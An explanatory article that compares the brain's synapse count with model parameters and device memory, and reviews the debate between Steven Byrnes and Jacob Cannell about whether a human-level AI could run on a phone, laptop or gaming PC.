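# Brain synapses and device memory: does memory limit how capable an AI on a phone or laptop can be?

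## What is being compared: synapses, parameters and device memory

The human brain has roughly a hundred trillion synapses, the connections through which nerve cells pass signals to one another. Most neuroscientists think the brain stores what it learns largely in the strengths of these connections. Current AI systems also learn by adjusting connection strengths, which are stored in a computer's memory as numbers called parameters, or weights. A high-end phone has about 12 gigabytes of main memory, enough for a few tens of billions of parameters at most. That is far fewer than the brain's synapses, which is one reason to suspect that an AI on a phone or laptop can never become very capable. How good a reason it is depends on how closely a synapse resembles a parameter and on what a device has to do with the parameters it stores.

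The question is about running a trained model. Training a large model takes thousands of processors in a data center weeks or months, so it will not happen on a phone. The standard for capability is human-level AI, meaning a system that can do intellectual work, including new science, as well as a capable person.

The answer affects how well governments can regulate AI. A large data center is hard to hide and belongs to a company that regulators can identify, but a trained model is a file that anyone can copy. If a human-level model fits on personal devices, rules that apply only to large data centers will miss most of the places where people run it. If it needs a hundred terabytes of fast memory, those rules will cover nearly everyone who can run one.

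### Why people equate synapses with parameters

When a neuron (a nerve cell) fires, an electrical pulse travels along its output fiber to the synapses at the end. There the pulse usually releases a chemical into a narrow gap, and the chemical makes the neuron on the far side a little more or less likely to fire. The size of that effect is the strength of the synapse, and it changes with learning.

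An artificial neural network roughly copies this arrangement. Each unit takes in numbers x₁, x₂, x₃, … from other units, multiplies each by a weight, and adds the products to get w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + … It then passes the sum through a simple function and sends the result on. A training program adjusts the weights slightly, many millions of times, to improve the network's output. Counting one parameter per synapse is based on the similarity between a weight and the strength of a synapse, since each sets how much one unit affects another and each changes with learning.

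The match is loose, though, because a synapse stores its strength and applies it in the same place, and signals pass through the brain's synapses in parallel. In a phone, parameters are stored in a memory chip, and the processor must fetch each one over wires before multiplying by it. The processor's own memory holds only some tens of megabytes, so unless the model is very small, the processor must fetch the same parameters again the next time it needs them. A device can therefore have too little memory to hold the parameters, or have enough but read them too slowly. Only the first limit has an obvious counterpart in the brain.

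A parameter can also do the same job in many places, and in this respect one parameter may be equivalent to a great many synapses. For example, an image-recognition network may look for edges with a three-by-three filter of nine weights. The program slides this filter over every position in the picture, so in a picture of a million pixels the nine weights take part in about nine million multiplications. The brain has no known way of copying the strength of one synapse to a million others, so it needs separate synapses for the left and right of the visual field, even where both do the same work. Language models also reuse parameters, applying the same weights to the first word of a text and the thousandth.

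Other differences favor the synapse. Its strength can change over fractions of a second as well as over years, while the parameters of most models stay fixed once training ends. The branches of a neuron also combine their inputs in more complicated ways than a plain sum, so imitating one synapse faithfully might take several parameters. Nobody has a conversion rate that settles all this, and the one-to-one count is a convention. (How many bits a synapse can hold is a further dispute.)

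### Where the hundred trillion comes from

Anatomists estimate the number of synapses in a human brain by stereology. They take small blocks of tissue from many places, count the synapses in thin slices of each block, and scale up to the whole volume. Most of this work covers the neocortex, the folded outer sheet that makes up most of the brain's volume.

Tang and colleagues, in *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001), used this method on the brains of five young men and estimated an average of 164 trillion neocortical synapses. The standard deviation between brains was 17 percent, and about two thirds of the variance came from imprecision in the estimate itself. The team also checked whether synapses disappear between death and preservation, using the brains of a dog, a cow and three pigs. A two-day delay lowered the density by 3.9 percent, which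 was not statistically significant. Pakkenberg and colleagues, in *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003), give a similar total of about 150 trillion.

The same figure can be derived from BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, an entry in a Harvard database of quantities in biology. It quotes a 2005 article by Drachman that gives 20 billion neocortical neurons with an average of 7,000 synapses each, or 140 trillion synapses in total and about a trillion per cubic centimeter. Drachman took his numbers from Pakkenberg and colleagues, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. A much higher estimate, 360 trillion for the cortex alone, also circulates but deserves little weight. It relies on a figure of 29,800 synapses per neuron, and BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex* notes that its curators could not find this figure in the paper credited with it.

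Getting from the neocortex to the whole brain takes some guesswork. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain*, from a research project that collects evidence on the future of AI, sets out one way of doing it:

- The neocortex holds about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses.
- It makes up about 80 percent of the brain's volume. If synapses are spread evenly by volume, the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many as the neocortex.
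- It uses about 44 percent of the brain's energy. If synapses follow energy use instead, the whole brain has about 2.3 times as many.
- The total is then between 1.8 × 10¹⁴ and 3.2 × 10¹⁴.

AI Impacts found no convincing measurements of synapse density outside the cortex, and suspects that the familiar figure of 10¹⁴ synapses comes from assuming that nearly all of the brain's synapses are in the neocortex. A fair range is therefore 1 to 3 × 10¹⁴.

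Multiplying the number of neurons by a typical number of synapses gives the wrong total because neurons differ so much in how many synapses they have. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, and about 70 billion of them are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head that helps to control movement. Nearly all of those are granule cells, which receive only about five synapses each, or some 0.35 trillion in total. The cerebellum also has around 15 million Purkinje cells with up to 200,000 synapses each, which add at most 3 trillion. The cerebellum therefore has about four fifths of the brain's neurons but perhaps only 1 to 3 percent of its synapses. An older version of the Wikipedia article applied the cortical average of 7,000 synapses to every neuron in the brain and arrived at 7 × 10¹⁴, which AI Impacts identifies as a probable error.

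### How a device stores and reads a model

A bit is a single 0 or 1, and a byte is eight bits. A gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes and a terabyte (TB) is a trillion.

Main memory, or DRAM, is the fast memory that a processor works from. It loses its contents when the power goes off. The operating system and open apps use some of it, so a 12 GB phone has well under 12 GB free for a model. Flash storage keeps photos, apps and other files when the device is off. It costs much less per gigabyte and devices have far more of it, but the processor reads it many times more slowly.

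Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the processor can read from memory each second. It equals the width of the connection multiplied by the number of transfers per second. Last year's iPhone 17 Pro has a 64-bit connection that makes 9.6 billion transfers a second, which comes to 76.8 GB/s.

A language model works on tokens, units of text about as long as a short word. It handles a request in two phases. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once, so each parameter fetched from memory serves many tokens, and the speed of arithmetic tends to be the limit. This speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of operations on decimal numbers per second. In decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. The processor has to go through the parameters again for every new token, and it does little arithmetic with each. A phone that reads 115 GB/s from memory can write at most about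 29 tokens per second with a 4 GB model, however fast its arithmetic. Laptop makers now advertise on this basis. Apple (2026) listed faster token generation among the benefits of higher memory bandwidth when it announced its M5 Max chip in March, and Popular Science's *10 things to know about Apple's new M5 Pro and M5 Max* singled out the bandwidth figures as the ones that matter to people who run language models on their own machines.

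Engineers can shrink a model by quantization, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits. A model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter and 4 GB at 4 bits. Rounding the parameters makes the model somewhat less accurate, but it also speeds up decode because the processor has fewer bytes to read.

Another way to reduce the work per token is to use a mixture of experts, a model divided into many blocks that uses only a few of them for each token. The parameters used for a given token are called active parameters, and they can be a small fraction of those the model stores.

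One demonstration involves nearly all of these terms. In *iPhone 17 Pro Successfully Demonstrated Running A 400B Large Language Model*, Omar Sohail described a phone with 12 GB of main memory running a model with 400 billion parameters. Even after quantization, such a model needs at least 200 GB, which matches 4 bits per parameter. The software kept the model in flash and streamed the blocks needed for each token into main memory, which was possible only because the model was a mixture of experts. The model generated 0.6 tokens per second, or one word every 1.5 to 2 seconds.

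### Personal devices in late 2026

Apple does not publish how much main memory its phones have. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max* (2026) took the figure of 12 GB, unchanged from the year before, from Xcode, Apple's program for app developers. For the bandwidth of the iPhone 18 Pro, Apple (2026) says only that it is 50 percent higher than the previous chip's. The previous chip had 76.8 GB/s, so the new one has about 115 GB/s. According to Notebookcheck's *Apple A20 Pro debuts with 7-core GPU, 32-core Neural Engine*, the increase fits leaks about a connection 96 bits wide instead of 64, but Apple has not disclosed the width. The laptop figures come directly from Apple's *MacBook Pro Technical Specifications*.

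| Device | Main memory | Memory bandwidth | Flash storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-range phone (iPhone 17) | 8 GB | about 68 GB/s | 256–512 GB |
| Flagship phone (iPhone 18 Pro) | 12 GB | about 115 GB/s (estimate) | 256 GB–2 TB |
| Ordinary laptop (MacBook Pro, M6) | 16–32 GB | 153–170 GB/s | 1–4 TB |
| Laptop with large shared memory (MacBook Pro, top M5 Max) | 48–128 GB | 614 GB/s | 2–8 TB |
| Gaming graphics card (Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090) | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | none of its own |

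The iPhone 17 is at the expensive end of the middle range, so many phones in use have less memory than the first row shows. The MacBook's general processor and graphics processor share one pool of memory, and a model can occupy most of it. A gaming card has its own 32 GB of memory, separate from the computer's, and its very high bandwidth applies only to data that fits there. The laptop can hold a model about four times as large, but the card reads its own memory about three times as fast.

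### One byte per synapse

A simple comparison assumes 10¹⁴ synapses at one byte each, which comes to 100 TB, about 8,300 times the main memory of a 12 GB phone. At 4 bits per synapse, a size engineers often use for quantized parameters, the total is 50 TB, about 4,200 times the phone's memory. The phone could hold 24 billion 4-bit parameters if nothing else used its memory, or about one parameter for every 4,200 synapses.

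Other devices come closer. The largest laptop in the table has 128 GB of memory, about 1/780 of 100 TB. Counting flash storage narrows the gap more than moving to a better laptop does. Fifty phones with 2 TB of flash each, or about a dozen laptops with 8 TB each, could store 100 TB. At 4 bits per synapse, seven of those laptops would be enough.

Even with enough main memory to hold a model with 100 TB of parameters, a phone with a bandwidth of 115 GB/s would need more than fourteen minutes per token if it had to read every parameter each time. The best laptop would need nearly three minutes. A mixture-of-experts model would take less time, in proportion to the share of its parameters active for each token, but it would still need somewhere to store the full 100 TB.

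The synapse count behind the 100 TB estimate is accurate to within a factor of about three, and using the top of the range would raise the total to about 320 TB. The figure of one byte per synapse, which allows 256 different strengths, is much less certain. It comes from the way computers store numbers rather than from measurements of synapses. The estimate also describes storage capacity, which is how much the synapses could hold. Stored information is the amount of learned content they do hold, and it can be much smaller. For example, a 2 TB phone with a hundred photos on it has a large capacity but little stored information.

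The count also includes the whole brain, with the large part of the cortex that handles vision and the regions that control movement. An AI that does intellectual work on a phone may not need all of that capacity, but leaving out half the brain only reduces the factor from 8,300 to about 4,200. To close a gap that large, each parameter would have to do the work of thousands of synapses, or most of the brain's capacity would have to be unnecessary for intellectual work.

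## The view that memory must match the brain's synapses

At one byte per synapse, the brain has a capacity of 100 TB, but a person may learn far less than that in a lifetime. Jacob Cannell accepts this and still expects human-level AI to need memory on roughly the 100 TB scale, because he thinks a network that works as quickly as the brain, with as little arithmetic and energy, has to be large even if the knowledge in it would compress into a small file.

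*My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* describes Cannell as a prolific blogger on neuroscience and AI safety who also runs a startup. He explained his view in essays and in comments on Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). Byrnes had estimated that everything an adult has learned would fit in about 10 GB. He also gave 75 percent odds that a single gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, defining human-level as able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. Cannell replied that Byrnes had measured the wrong thing.

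### A large slow memory or a small fast one

Most AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel. Cannell estimates in *Brain Efficiency* that a single GPU from 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at the brain's own slow pace. But the GPU has less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold that network. Holding it would take about 1,000 GPUs, which together could do the arithmetic for 1,000 copies of the network.

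*Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* makes a similar comparison with the H100, a newer Nvidia chip for data centers. The chip does 3 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, about the article's estimate of the brain's computing power, but has only 80 GB of memory against the brain's 100 TB. Matching the brain's memory would therefore take 1,250 chips. Both calculations assume one parameter per synapse, so their agreement is not evidence for that assumption.

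Cannell attributes the brain's design to the energy needed to move data. In a GPU, about 3 centimeters separate the memory from the processor. Reading 10¹⁵ bits across that distance takes nearly 3 kilojoules, and doing it 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts. The brain keeps each synapse's strength in place and sends only the neurons' signals over long distances, so it moves about 10,000 times fewer numbers. It can therefore have an enormous memory, provided that it runs slowly.

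He thinks this is a good tradeoff because anything that learns must record what it observes. He calculates that at roughly 5 bits per synapse, the brain can store about as many bits as a lifetime of sensory input contains after compression, and he doubts that this is a coincidence. With 10¹⁴ synapses, the total would be about 60 TB, or half a million bits for every second of thirty years. The match is weak evidence, since people forget most of what they see and hear. Cannell did not rely on it in 2023, when he wrote that the brain's true information capacity is probably much smaller than 10¹⁴ bytes.

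The separation of memory from processor, which engineers call the von Neumann bottleneck, matters more in Cannell's *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022). By his figures, a GPU of that year could do up to 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes per second from memory. He concluded that memory and memory bandwidth would constrain human-level AI on GPUs more than arithmetic would, and that early systems would probably need 100 to 1,000 high-end GPUs. He allowed that a huge breakthrough could change this. He also wrote, in a comment on *Brain Efficiency*, that AI researchers lack the right algorithms more than they lack hardware. On this view, memory determines the smallest machine that could run a human-level AI, but building one would also require the right algorithms.

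A data center can share a model's memory among many users. Cannell expects a cluster of 1,000 GPUs to run 100 to 1,000 AI agents at human speed or faster if the agents share most of their memory, because each parameter that a processor fetches then serves all of them. A phone usually runs one conversation for one owner, so if a human-level model takes 100 TB, the phone needs all 100 TB for one person, while a data center can share that memory among hundreds.

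### Compactness against speed

An RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 GB per second, so Byrnes reasoned that it could go through 10 GB of learned content 100 times a second. Cannell answered that the compressed size of the content is unrelated to the size of a circuit that runs efficiently. He wrote that efficient circuits are "never also efficient in terms of information compression".

His example from computer graphics is a neural radiance field, or NeRF, a small neural network that stores a three-dimensional scene. Given the coordinates of a point, it returns the color and density there. Training spreads the scene across all the weights, so a program has to use every weight to compute the values at a single point. The work per point therefore grows in proportion to the number of weights.

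A tree stores the same scene by dividing the space into eight boxes, each of those into eight smaller ones, and so on. The program finds a point by choosing one box at each level. A grid with 1,000 cells along each side has a billion cells, and reaching any one of them takes ten choices. A hash table is faster still, because the program calculates from the coordinates where the entry should be and usually finds it at once. A NeRF with a million weights would hold this scene in about a thousandth of the memory, but it would need about a million multiplications per point.

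Cannell thinks the brain's language areas differ from a language model in the same way. He believes the two compute much the same thing, but the brain uses a large network in which only a few connections are active at any moment, while the model stores the content in fewer weights and uses all of them for every token. On this view, compressing the brain's network into 10 GB would save memory but require much more arithmetic.

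Programmers often make this trade, for example when they store a table of answers to avoid recomputing them. But "never" is too strong, because quantization makes a model smaller and faster at the same time. A phone writing an answer spends most of its time waiting for memory, so a little extra arithmetic adds almost no time. The brain doesn't have this wait. Making a model compact therefore helps more on a phone than it would in the brain, so the brain's size is a poor guide to the best model size for a phone.

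Mixture-of-experts models are better evidence for Cannell's view because they are a step toward the large, mostly idle network he describes. But the one that ran on an iPhone kept its idle blocks in flash storage, so a large network does not have to fit entirely in fast memory if the user will accept 0.6 tokens per second.

### Running a brain-sized network on a graphics card

Cannell and Byrnes agree fairly closely on how many synaptic events occur in the brain each second. If 10¹⁴ synapses each pass on about one signal per second, the total is 10¹⁴ events per second. Byrnes allows one operation per event, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and an RTX 4090 can do 8.3 × 10¹³. Cannell accepts the number of events but denies that the card could process them at that rate.

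The card reaches its full speed only on dense matrix multiplication. To run the brain's network this way, a program would lay out the connections as a table, with a row for each receiving neuron, a column for each sending neuron, and a zero wherever two neurons do not connect. Cannell's estimate of the arithmetic goes as follows:

- Even among neighboring neurons in the cortex, at most one possible connection in ten exists, so 10¹⁴ synapses need a table with 10¹⁵ cells, most of them zero.
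- The program goes through the whole table 100 times a second, whether or not a given neuron has fired.
- The total is 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a thousand times Byrnes's figure.

Software that skipped the zeros and the silent neurons would have only the 10¹⁴ events per second to handle. The card could manage that arithmetic, but its memory bandwidth would be too low. Multiplying two N × N matrices takes about 2N³ operations on 2N² numbers, so the card uses each number it fetches in about N operations. Running a single brain means multiplying one matrix by one list of signals, which takes 2N² operations on N² weights, or two operations for each weight fetched. Cannell assumes that each event requires reading one byte, for a total of 10¹⁴ bytes per second. An RTX 4090 reads 10¹² bytes per second, so he concludes that the network would need 100 of these cards.

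By his own assumptions, it would need many more. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, so 100 of them hold 2.4 TB, while 10¹⁴ weights at one byte each would fill more than 4,000 cards. Capacity is therefore a tighter limit than bandwidth by a factor of about forty. The bandwidth figure is also optimistic, because it assumes the software can read only the weights of neurons that have just fired. Reading all the weights 100 times a second would take 10¹⁶ bytes per second.

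A flagship phone that reads memory at about 115 GB/s is nearly 900 times too slow to reach even the lower figure. The fastest laptop chip in the previous section's table, at 614 GB/s, is about 160 times too slow.

All these figures are for a computer that imitates the brain's network synapse by synapse. Byrnes doubts that a human-level AI would have to work that way. He compares that approach to multiplying two numbers on a laptop by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator, which gives the right answer but takes orders of magnitude longer than multiplying them directly.

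### An estimate of 68 TB

Another commenter under Byrnes's post, a computer engineer who works on chips for running trained models, made a separate estimate:

- The brain has 68 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 6.8 × 10¹³ synapses.
- Electrical and biological noise limits each synapse to about 8 bits of precision, so the weights take up 68 TB.
- Each synapse does one multiplication and one addition 1,000 times a second, for 6.8 × 10¹⁶ such steps per second.
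- Seventeen H100s could do this at their peak speed, and 48 would allow for the inefficiency of real programs. Those 48 have 3.84 TB of memory between them, about 5 percent of what the weights need.
- Holding all the weights takes about 20 times as much hardware, or 960 GPUs. The engineer put the price at $24 million, and perhaps $50 million with the rest of the equipment.

The first line does not match the anatomy because it applies one average to both the neurons of the neocortex and the far more sparsely connected neurons of the cerebellum. The total is still within a factor of five of the measured range. The rate of 1,000 updates per second is far above the average Byrnes and Cannell use, which is one signal per second or less. A lower rate would reduce the arithmetic but not the memory, so memory would make up even more of the cost.

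The engineer also argued, wrongly in the case of main memory, that repetition in the brain does not help a computer save memory. The brain processes each small patch of the retina's image in a similar way, so a disk needs only one copy of the procedure. The engineer claimed that a computer needs a separate copy in memory for each patch to process them all at once, but an image-recognition network keeps a single set of filter weights in main memory for the whole picture. Several processing units may hold their own temporary copies, but these take very little space.

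Byrnes asked why software should copy the brain neuron for neuron. He described a simplified theory in which synapses sit in clusters of ten along a neuron's branches. A cluster triggers only if all ten synapses receive signals at the same moment, and one triggered cluster is enough to make the neuron fire an electrical spike. A program could apply this rule by giving the neurons serial numbers and looking up combinations of them, without storing a weight for each synapse. Byrnes called the theory a caricature, and neuroscientists disagree about which details of real neurons matter to what the brain computes. The example also does not show that the program would save memory. Byrnes suggested that it might use hash tables, which Cannell gives as an example of a structure that uses extra memory to gain speed.

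Byrnes's better argument was that existing networks handle language, speech, images and the control of movement with 100 to 100,000 times less memory than 68 TB. In response, the engineer conceded that an AI probably would not need exactly 68 TB but still held that a 4090 would not be enough. The engineer suggested keeping many specialized networks in storage and loading only those suited to the current task, with a delay at each switch.

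### GPT-3 and the brain's language areas

If large networks save arithmetic, the brain should need much less arithmetic than a compact model for the same amount of thinking. Byrnes tested this on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2020. He assumed that a tenth of the cortex does the same kind of work as GPT-3, and that one run of the model corresponds to a 0.3-second thought. If the whole cortex runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, that thought takes 3 × 10¹² operations. Byrnes estimated that GPT-3 uses 3 × 10¹¹, a tenth as many, which is the opposite of what Cannell's argument predicts.

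Cannell corrected the figure for GPT-3 to about 8 × 10¹¹. He put the brain at 3 × 10¹¹ to 3 × 10¹², depending on whether it does 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in total, and concluded that, within the uncertainty, the two do about the same amount of arithmetic. Both men had counted a backward pass, which only training requires. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 3.5 × 10¹¹, which is close to Byrnes's original number. A tenth of the brain's synapses is 10¹³, more than fifty times GPT-3's parameters, but on these figures the extra size does not clearly save arithmetic.

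Cannell pointed out that the brain uses far less energy. Byrnes replied that even a machine drawing 1,000 times the brain's 20 watts would cost only about $2 an hour in electricity. At that price, energy use may not be an obstacle for a data center, but no phone or laptop can draw 20 kilowatts.

The comparison is fair only if GPT-3 and the language areas do the same job. Cannell cited brain-imaging studies in which activity inside language models predicted activity in people's brains, in one case about as well as the noise in the recordings allowed. Byrnes thought the resemblance could be misleading. He imagined that the visual cortex was a convolutional network, which slides one filter over a whole image, and that scientists knew only of networks without shared filters. They would find similar features in similar layers and wrongly conclude that the cortex was one of the networks they knew.

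The commenter hold_my_fish objected that Byrnes was assuming his conclusion when he took a 2022 language model to contain everything that human-level language requires. The objection was strong at the time, because those models often failed at tasks that called for deeper understanding. It is weaker now that models are much more capable, but the old arithmetic no longer settles the question either. Many models now write thousands of tokens of working before they answer a hard question, and each token takes another run through the model. In the other direction, mixture-of-experts models do less arithmetic per token than their size suggests.

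### Size as a substitute for data

Cannell accepted that the arithmetic comes out about even, but he put more weight on learning. He thinks a larger network learns more from each example, so the brain's size makes up for a shortage of data. He estimates that GPT-3 was trained on nearly a thousand times as much language as a person encounters. GPT-3's training text was about 300 billion tokens, so a person would encounter about 300 million, or roughly 20,000 words a day for thirty years. That is plausible for someone who reads and talks a good deal. For the brain, synapses are easier to come by than years of experience, whereas AI companies have plenty of text but pay heavily for memory, so they train smaller networks on more data.

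Cannell supports this view with scaling laws, formulas that relate a network's error to its number of parameters and the amount of data it trained on. He takes them to show that performance depends mostly on the total computation used in training, and much less on how designers divide it between size and data. Under these laws, though, a larger network can make up for less data only up to a point. In the best-known one, which DeepMind published with its Chinchilla model, part of the error shrinks only with more data. A brain-sized language model trained on 300 million tokens would still do badly by that formula. If people learn language well from so little text, something besides size must contribute, such as what they see and do, or a different way of learning. Byrnes favors the second explanation and doubts that these laws apply even approximately to the cortex.

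He later accepted part of the argument. In corrections added in June 2024, he wrote that he had failed to distinguish useful stored information from storage capacity, and that spare capacity helps a network learn. He pictures most of that capacity as tracking a huge number of unlikely hypotheses, in case evidence builds up for one of them. After training, engineers can discard the failed hypotheses and compress the rest into a much smaller network. He kept his odds at 75 percent, but said that his vague doubts about Cannell's position had turned into a specific one, that memory bandwidth might be a huge constraint after all.

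How much memory a phone needs depends a good deal on whether the model must keep learning after it is installed. If its parameters stay fixed, a data center can supply the spare capacity during training and send the phone only the compressed result. Byrnes believes that a real human-level AI must keep changing its parameters as it works, in which case the device would need spare capacity too. But he guesses that this updating matters less than 1 percent of the time, and that the AI could otherwise rely on a small compressed store of its current beliefs. If he is right, a device might keep the large network in flash storage, update it occasionally, and answer from a small copy in main memory. No one has built a human-level system that works this way, and if the large network took 100 TB, no current phone or laptop could store it.

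## The view that what a brain has learned would fit in a personal computer

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes gives 75 percent odds that a gaming PC of 2023 could run a human-level AI, largely because he estimates that everything an adult has learned would fit in about 10 GB. He also gives 85 percent odds that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 could run such an AI at a fifth of human speed or better.

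Both forecasts are for about three years after it becomes widely known how to build an AI that can do science as well as von Neumann, which gives engineers time to make the program efficient. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues that language models will never reach this level and that a different kind of algorithm, closer to the one in the human cortex, will replace them. His 75 percent is therefore not a forecast that engineers will get today's chatbots to run on a gaming PC.

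### From GPT-3 to 10 GB

The estimate has four steps:

- GPT-3's parameters take 700 GB at 32 bits each. Byrnes guesses that quantization and similar methods could reduce this to about 100 GB with little loss.
- GPT-3 contains far more than any one person knows about grammar, vocabulary, celebrities, insects and so on. Byrnes guesses 100 times more, so one person's knowledge of this kind would take about 1 GB, or 10¹⁰ bits.
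- Brain scans and studies of people with brain damage give a rough idea of where the cortex stores such knowledge. Byrnes thinks these areas make up about a tenth of it.
- If the other nine tenths store information at the same density, the whole cortex holds about 10 GB, or 10¹¹ bits. Divided among 10¹⁴ synapses, that is 0.001 bits per synapse.

The factor of 100 in the second step is the weakest number in this estimate, and the result is inversely proportional to it. If GPT-3 contained only ten times as much as a person knows, the cortex would hold 100 GB. If the two were equal, it would hold 1 TB, which is still a hundredth of 100 TB. The estimate could also be too high, because a 100 GB file can contain much less than 100 GB of knowledge.

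The fourth step covers everything a language model lacks, such as recognizing a face or catching a ball. Byrnes points out that separate networks already recognize speech, produce it, identify objects in images and control robots at least decently. He believes each of them would compress to less than 1 GB, and he asks what the hundreds of gigabytes would consist of if the cortex held that much. Performing decently is a lower standard than matching humans, especially for robots. But an AI that does intellectual work on a laptop doesn't need to catch a ball, so this part of the estimate could be very wrong without much effect on the answer.

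As a cross-check, Byrnes converts the total into a rate of learning. Storing 100 bits per second for 25 years comes to about 10 GB, and he thinks that rate is, if anything, too high. In plain text, 100 bits is about a dozen letters, so to reach 10 GB a person would have to learn roughly two words' worth of new information every second, day and night, without forgetting any of it. This argument relies on intuition rather than measurement, but laboratory studies of memory offer a more direct test.

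### A thousand synapses for every bit

If Byrnes is right, the brain uses about a thousand synapses to store each bit. He has a good explanation for this in the visual cortex, which can't reuse one filter everywhere the way an image-recognition network does. The visual cortex consists of hundreds of thousands of small columns, and if they all detect edges, each has to learn to do so separately. But it makes up only 18 percent of the neocortex, and Byrnes admits that he has no equally good explanation for most of the rest.

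Byrnes's more general explanation is that a synapse calculates as well as stores, so a fact used in 1,000 different calculations may need 1,000 synapses. In the comments under his post, he guessed that one working connection might take a cluster of ten synapses, with a similar cluster in each of ten neighboring groups of neurons, which alone would multiply the number of synapses by 100.

A reader with the username AI_WAIFU told him that brains probably contain 100 to 1,000 times less information than large language models. In AI_WAIFU's view, the brain has so many synapses partly because they help it learn from less data, as Cannell also thinks, and partly because neurons misfire and die, so it needs backups. A program running on a chip would not need those backups.

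Nobody has measured how much any of these effects contributes. Together they could plausibly amount to a factor of a thousand, or only a factor of ten. A factor of ten would put the brain's learned content at about 1 TB. So 0.001 bits per synapse is possible, but the estimate still depends on the comparison with GPT-3.

Chess gives some independent support. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, remarked in 2018 that playing chess much better than a human takes a brain very much smaller than an insect's. In a rough check, Byrnes guesses that the network in DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero has fewer than 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. AlphaZero also examines thousands of positions before each move, so computation makes up for some of what it doesn't store. Christiano thought that science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but said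 it was unclear how much better. He added that before computers played chess well, people would have said that chess took all of a person's intelligence.

### Kim Peek's 9,000 books

A commenter, Gunnar Zarncke, objected that some people have memorized more than Byrnes's estimate seems to allow. He cited Kim Peek, a savant who reportedly knew about 9,000 books almost word for word. At one megabyte per book, the books would take up 9 GB, nearly all of the 10 GB that Byrnes allowed for everything a person knows.

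Byrnes addressed this in corrections he added in June 2024. He calculated that the books would take only about 3 GB if Peek's brain stored references to whole words rather than to individual letters. That would fit within the original estimate and works out to about 30 bits per second over 25 years, less than a third of the rate in his cross-check. But Peek also memorized phone books, which are harder to compress because names and numbers don't follow the patterns of ordinary prose. Byrnes also wondered whether Peek could have memorized 9,000 books of random letters, or whether he stored an image of every letter, including any smudges. He couldn't answer these questions, so he called his 10 GB claim "pretty shaky" and said he was more comfortable with a limit of about 100 GB.

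The evidence is secondhand. Byrnes wrote that Peek had "supposedly" memorized the books, and had seen their number given as both 9,000 and 12,000. Zarncke mentioned tests in which Peek recalled more than 95 percent, but didn't say how many of the books the tests covered.

Even if the figures are right, they concern how much a brain can store, which may be far more than intellectual work requires. Zarncke himself compared Peek to a database, noting that until late in life Peek drew few connections between the things he had read. Zarncke suggested that recalling text exactly might trade off against combining it into an understanding of the world. Most scientists can't recite a single book, so 100 GB is better treated as an upper limit than as a new best estimate.

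### Whether 100 GB fits

Byrnes kept both forecasts after making the corrections, including the one about the spare capacity that learning needs. He explained in a footnote that he had already allowed for an error this large in his memory estimate. If memory does turn out to be a bottleneck, he thinks researchers will have plenty of ways around it.

His odds aren't higher mainly because there may be something he hasn't thought of, or because researchers may miss an important principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with sheer size. His original list of doubts also included the possibility that his whole argument about memory is confused and that a human-level AI needs 10 to 100 TB.

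The room for error that Byrnes describes is mostly in bandwidth. He thought it very likely that reading 10 GB a hundred times a second was enough for human-speed thinking, though he had no tight argument for it. An RTX 4090 could read 100 GB only ten times a second, which might still be enough. Capacity is the bigger problem, because 100 GB is far more than the 16 GB of memory Byrnes assumed for a graphics card, or even the 24 GB of a real RTX 4090.

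Some other personal machines can hold the learned content in memory. A price comparison by the company Hellas lists three small desktop computers, from Apple, Nvidia and AMD, each with 128 GB of shared memory, at $2,499 to $4,699. At those prices, they compete with high-end gaming PCs. The table shows how many times per second various machines could read through all the learned content.

| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Reads of 10 GB per second | Reads of 100 GB per second |
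|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 18 Pro | 12 GB | about 115 GB/s | does not quite fit | does not fit |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 card | 24 GB | about 1,000 GB/s | 100 | does not fit |
| MacBook Pro, top M5 Max | 128 GB | 614 GB/s | 61 | 6.1 |
| Apple Mac Studio, M4 Max | 128 GB | 546 GB/s | 55 | 5.5 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | 27 | 2.7 |
| AMD Strix Halo mini-PC | 128 GB | 256 GB/s | 26 | 2.6 |

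Whether six reads per second would be enough depends on an algorithm that nobody has written. In the 0.3 seconds that Byrnes allows for a thought, the MacBook could read 100 GB nearly twice and the mini-PC almost once.

A program may not have to read everything it has stored for every thought, though. Byrnes imagines Alice showing Bob a painting and asking what it reminds him of. Bob has no idea until she mentions a silly drawing she made of him in eighth grade, and then he sees the resemblance immediately. If Bob's brain compared the painting with everything he had ever seen, he wouldn't have needed the hint. Byrnes concludes that the overwhelming majority of a person's memories lie dormant at any time, until another thought leads to them.

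An AI that worked the same way could keep most of its 100 GB in slower storage and load only what it needed. A gaming PC has room for this because it has main memory and flash storage as well as the memory on its graphics card. Byrnes calls this a possibility, since it depends on how the AI works. It seems reasonable for memories of events, but a person uses grammar and general habits of reasoning almost constantly. Nobody knows how much of the 100 GB those would take up.

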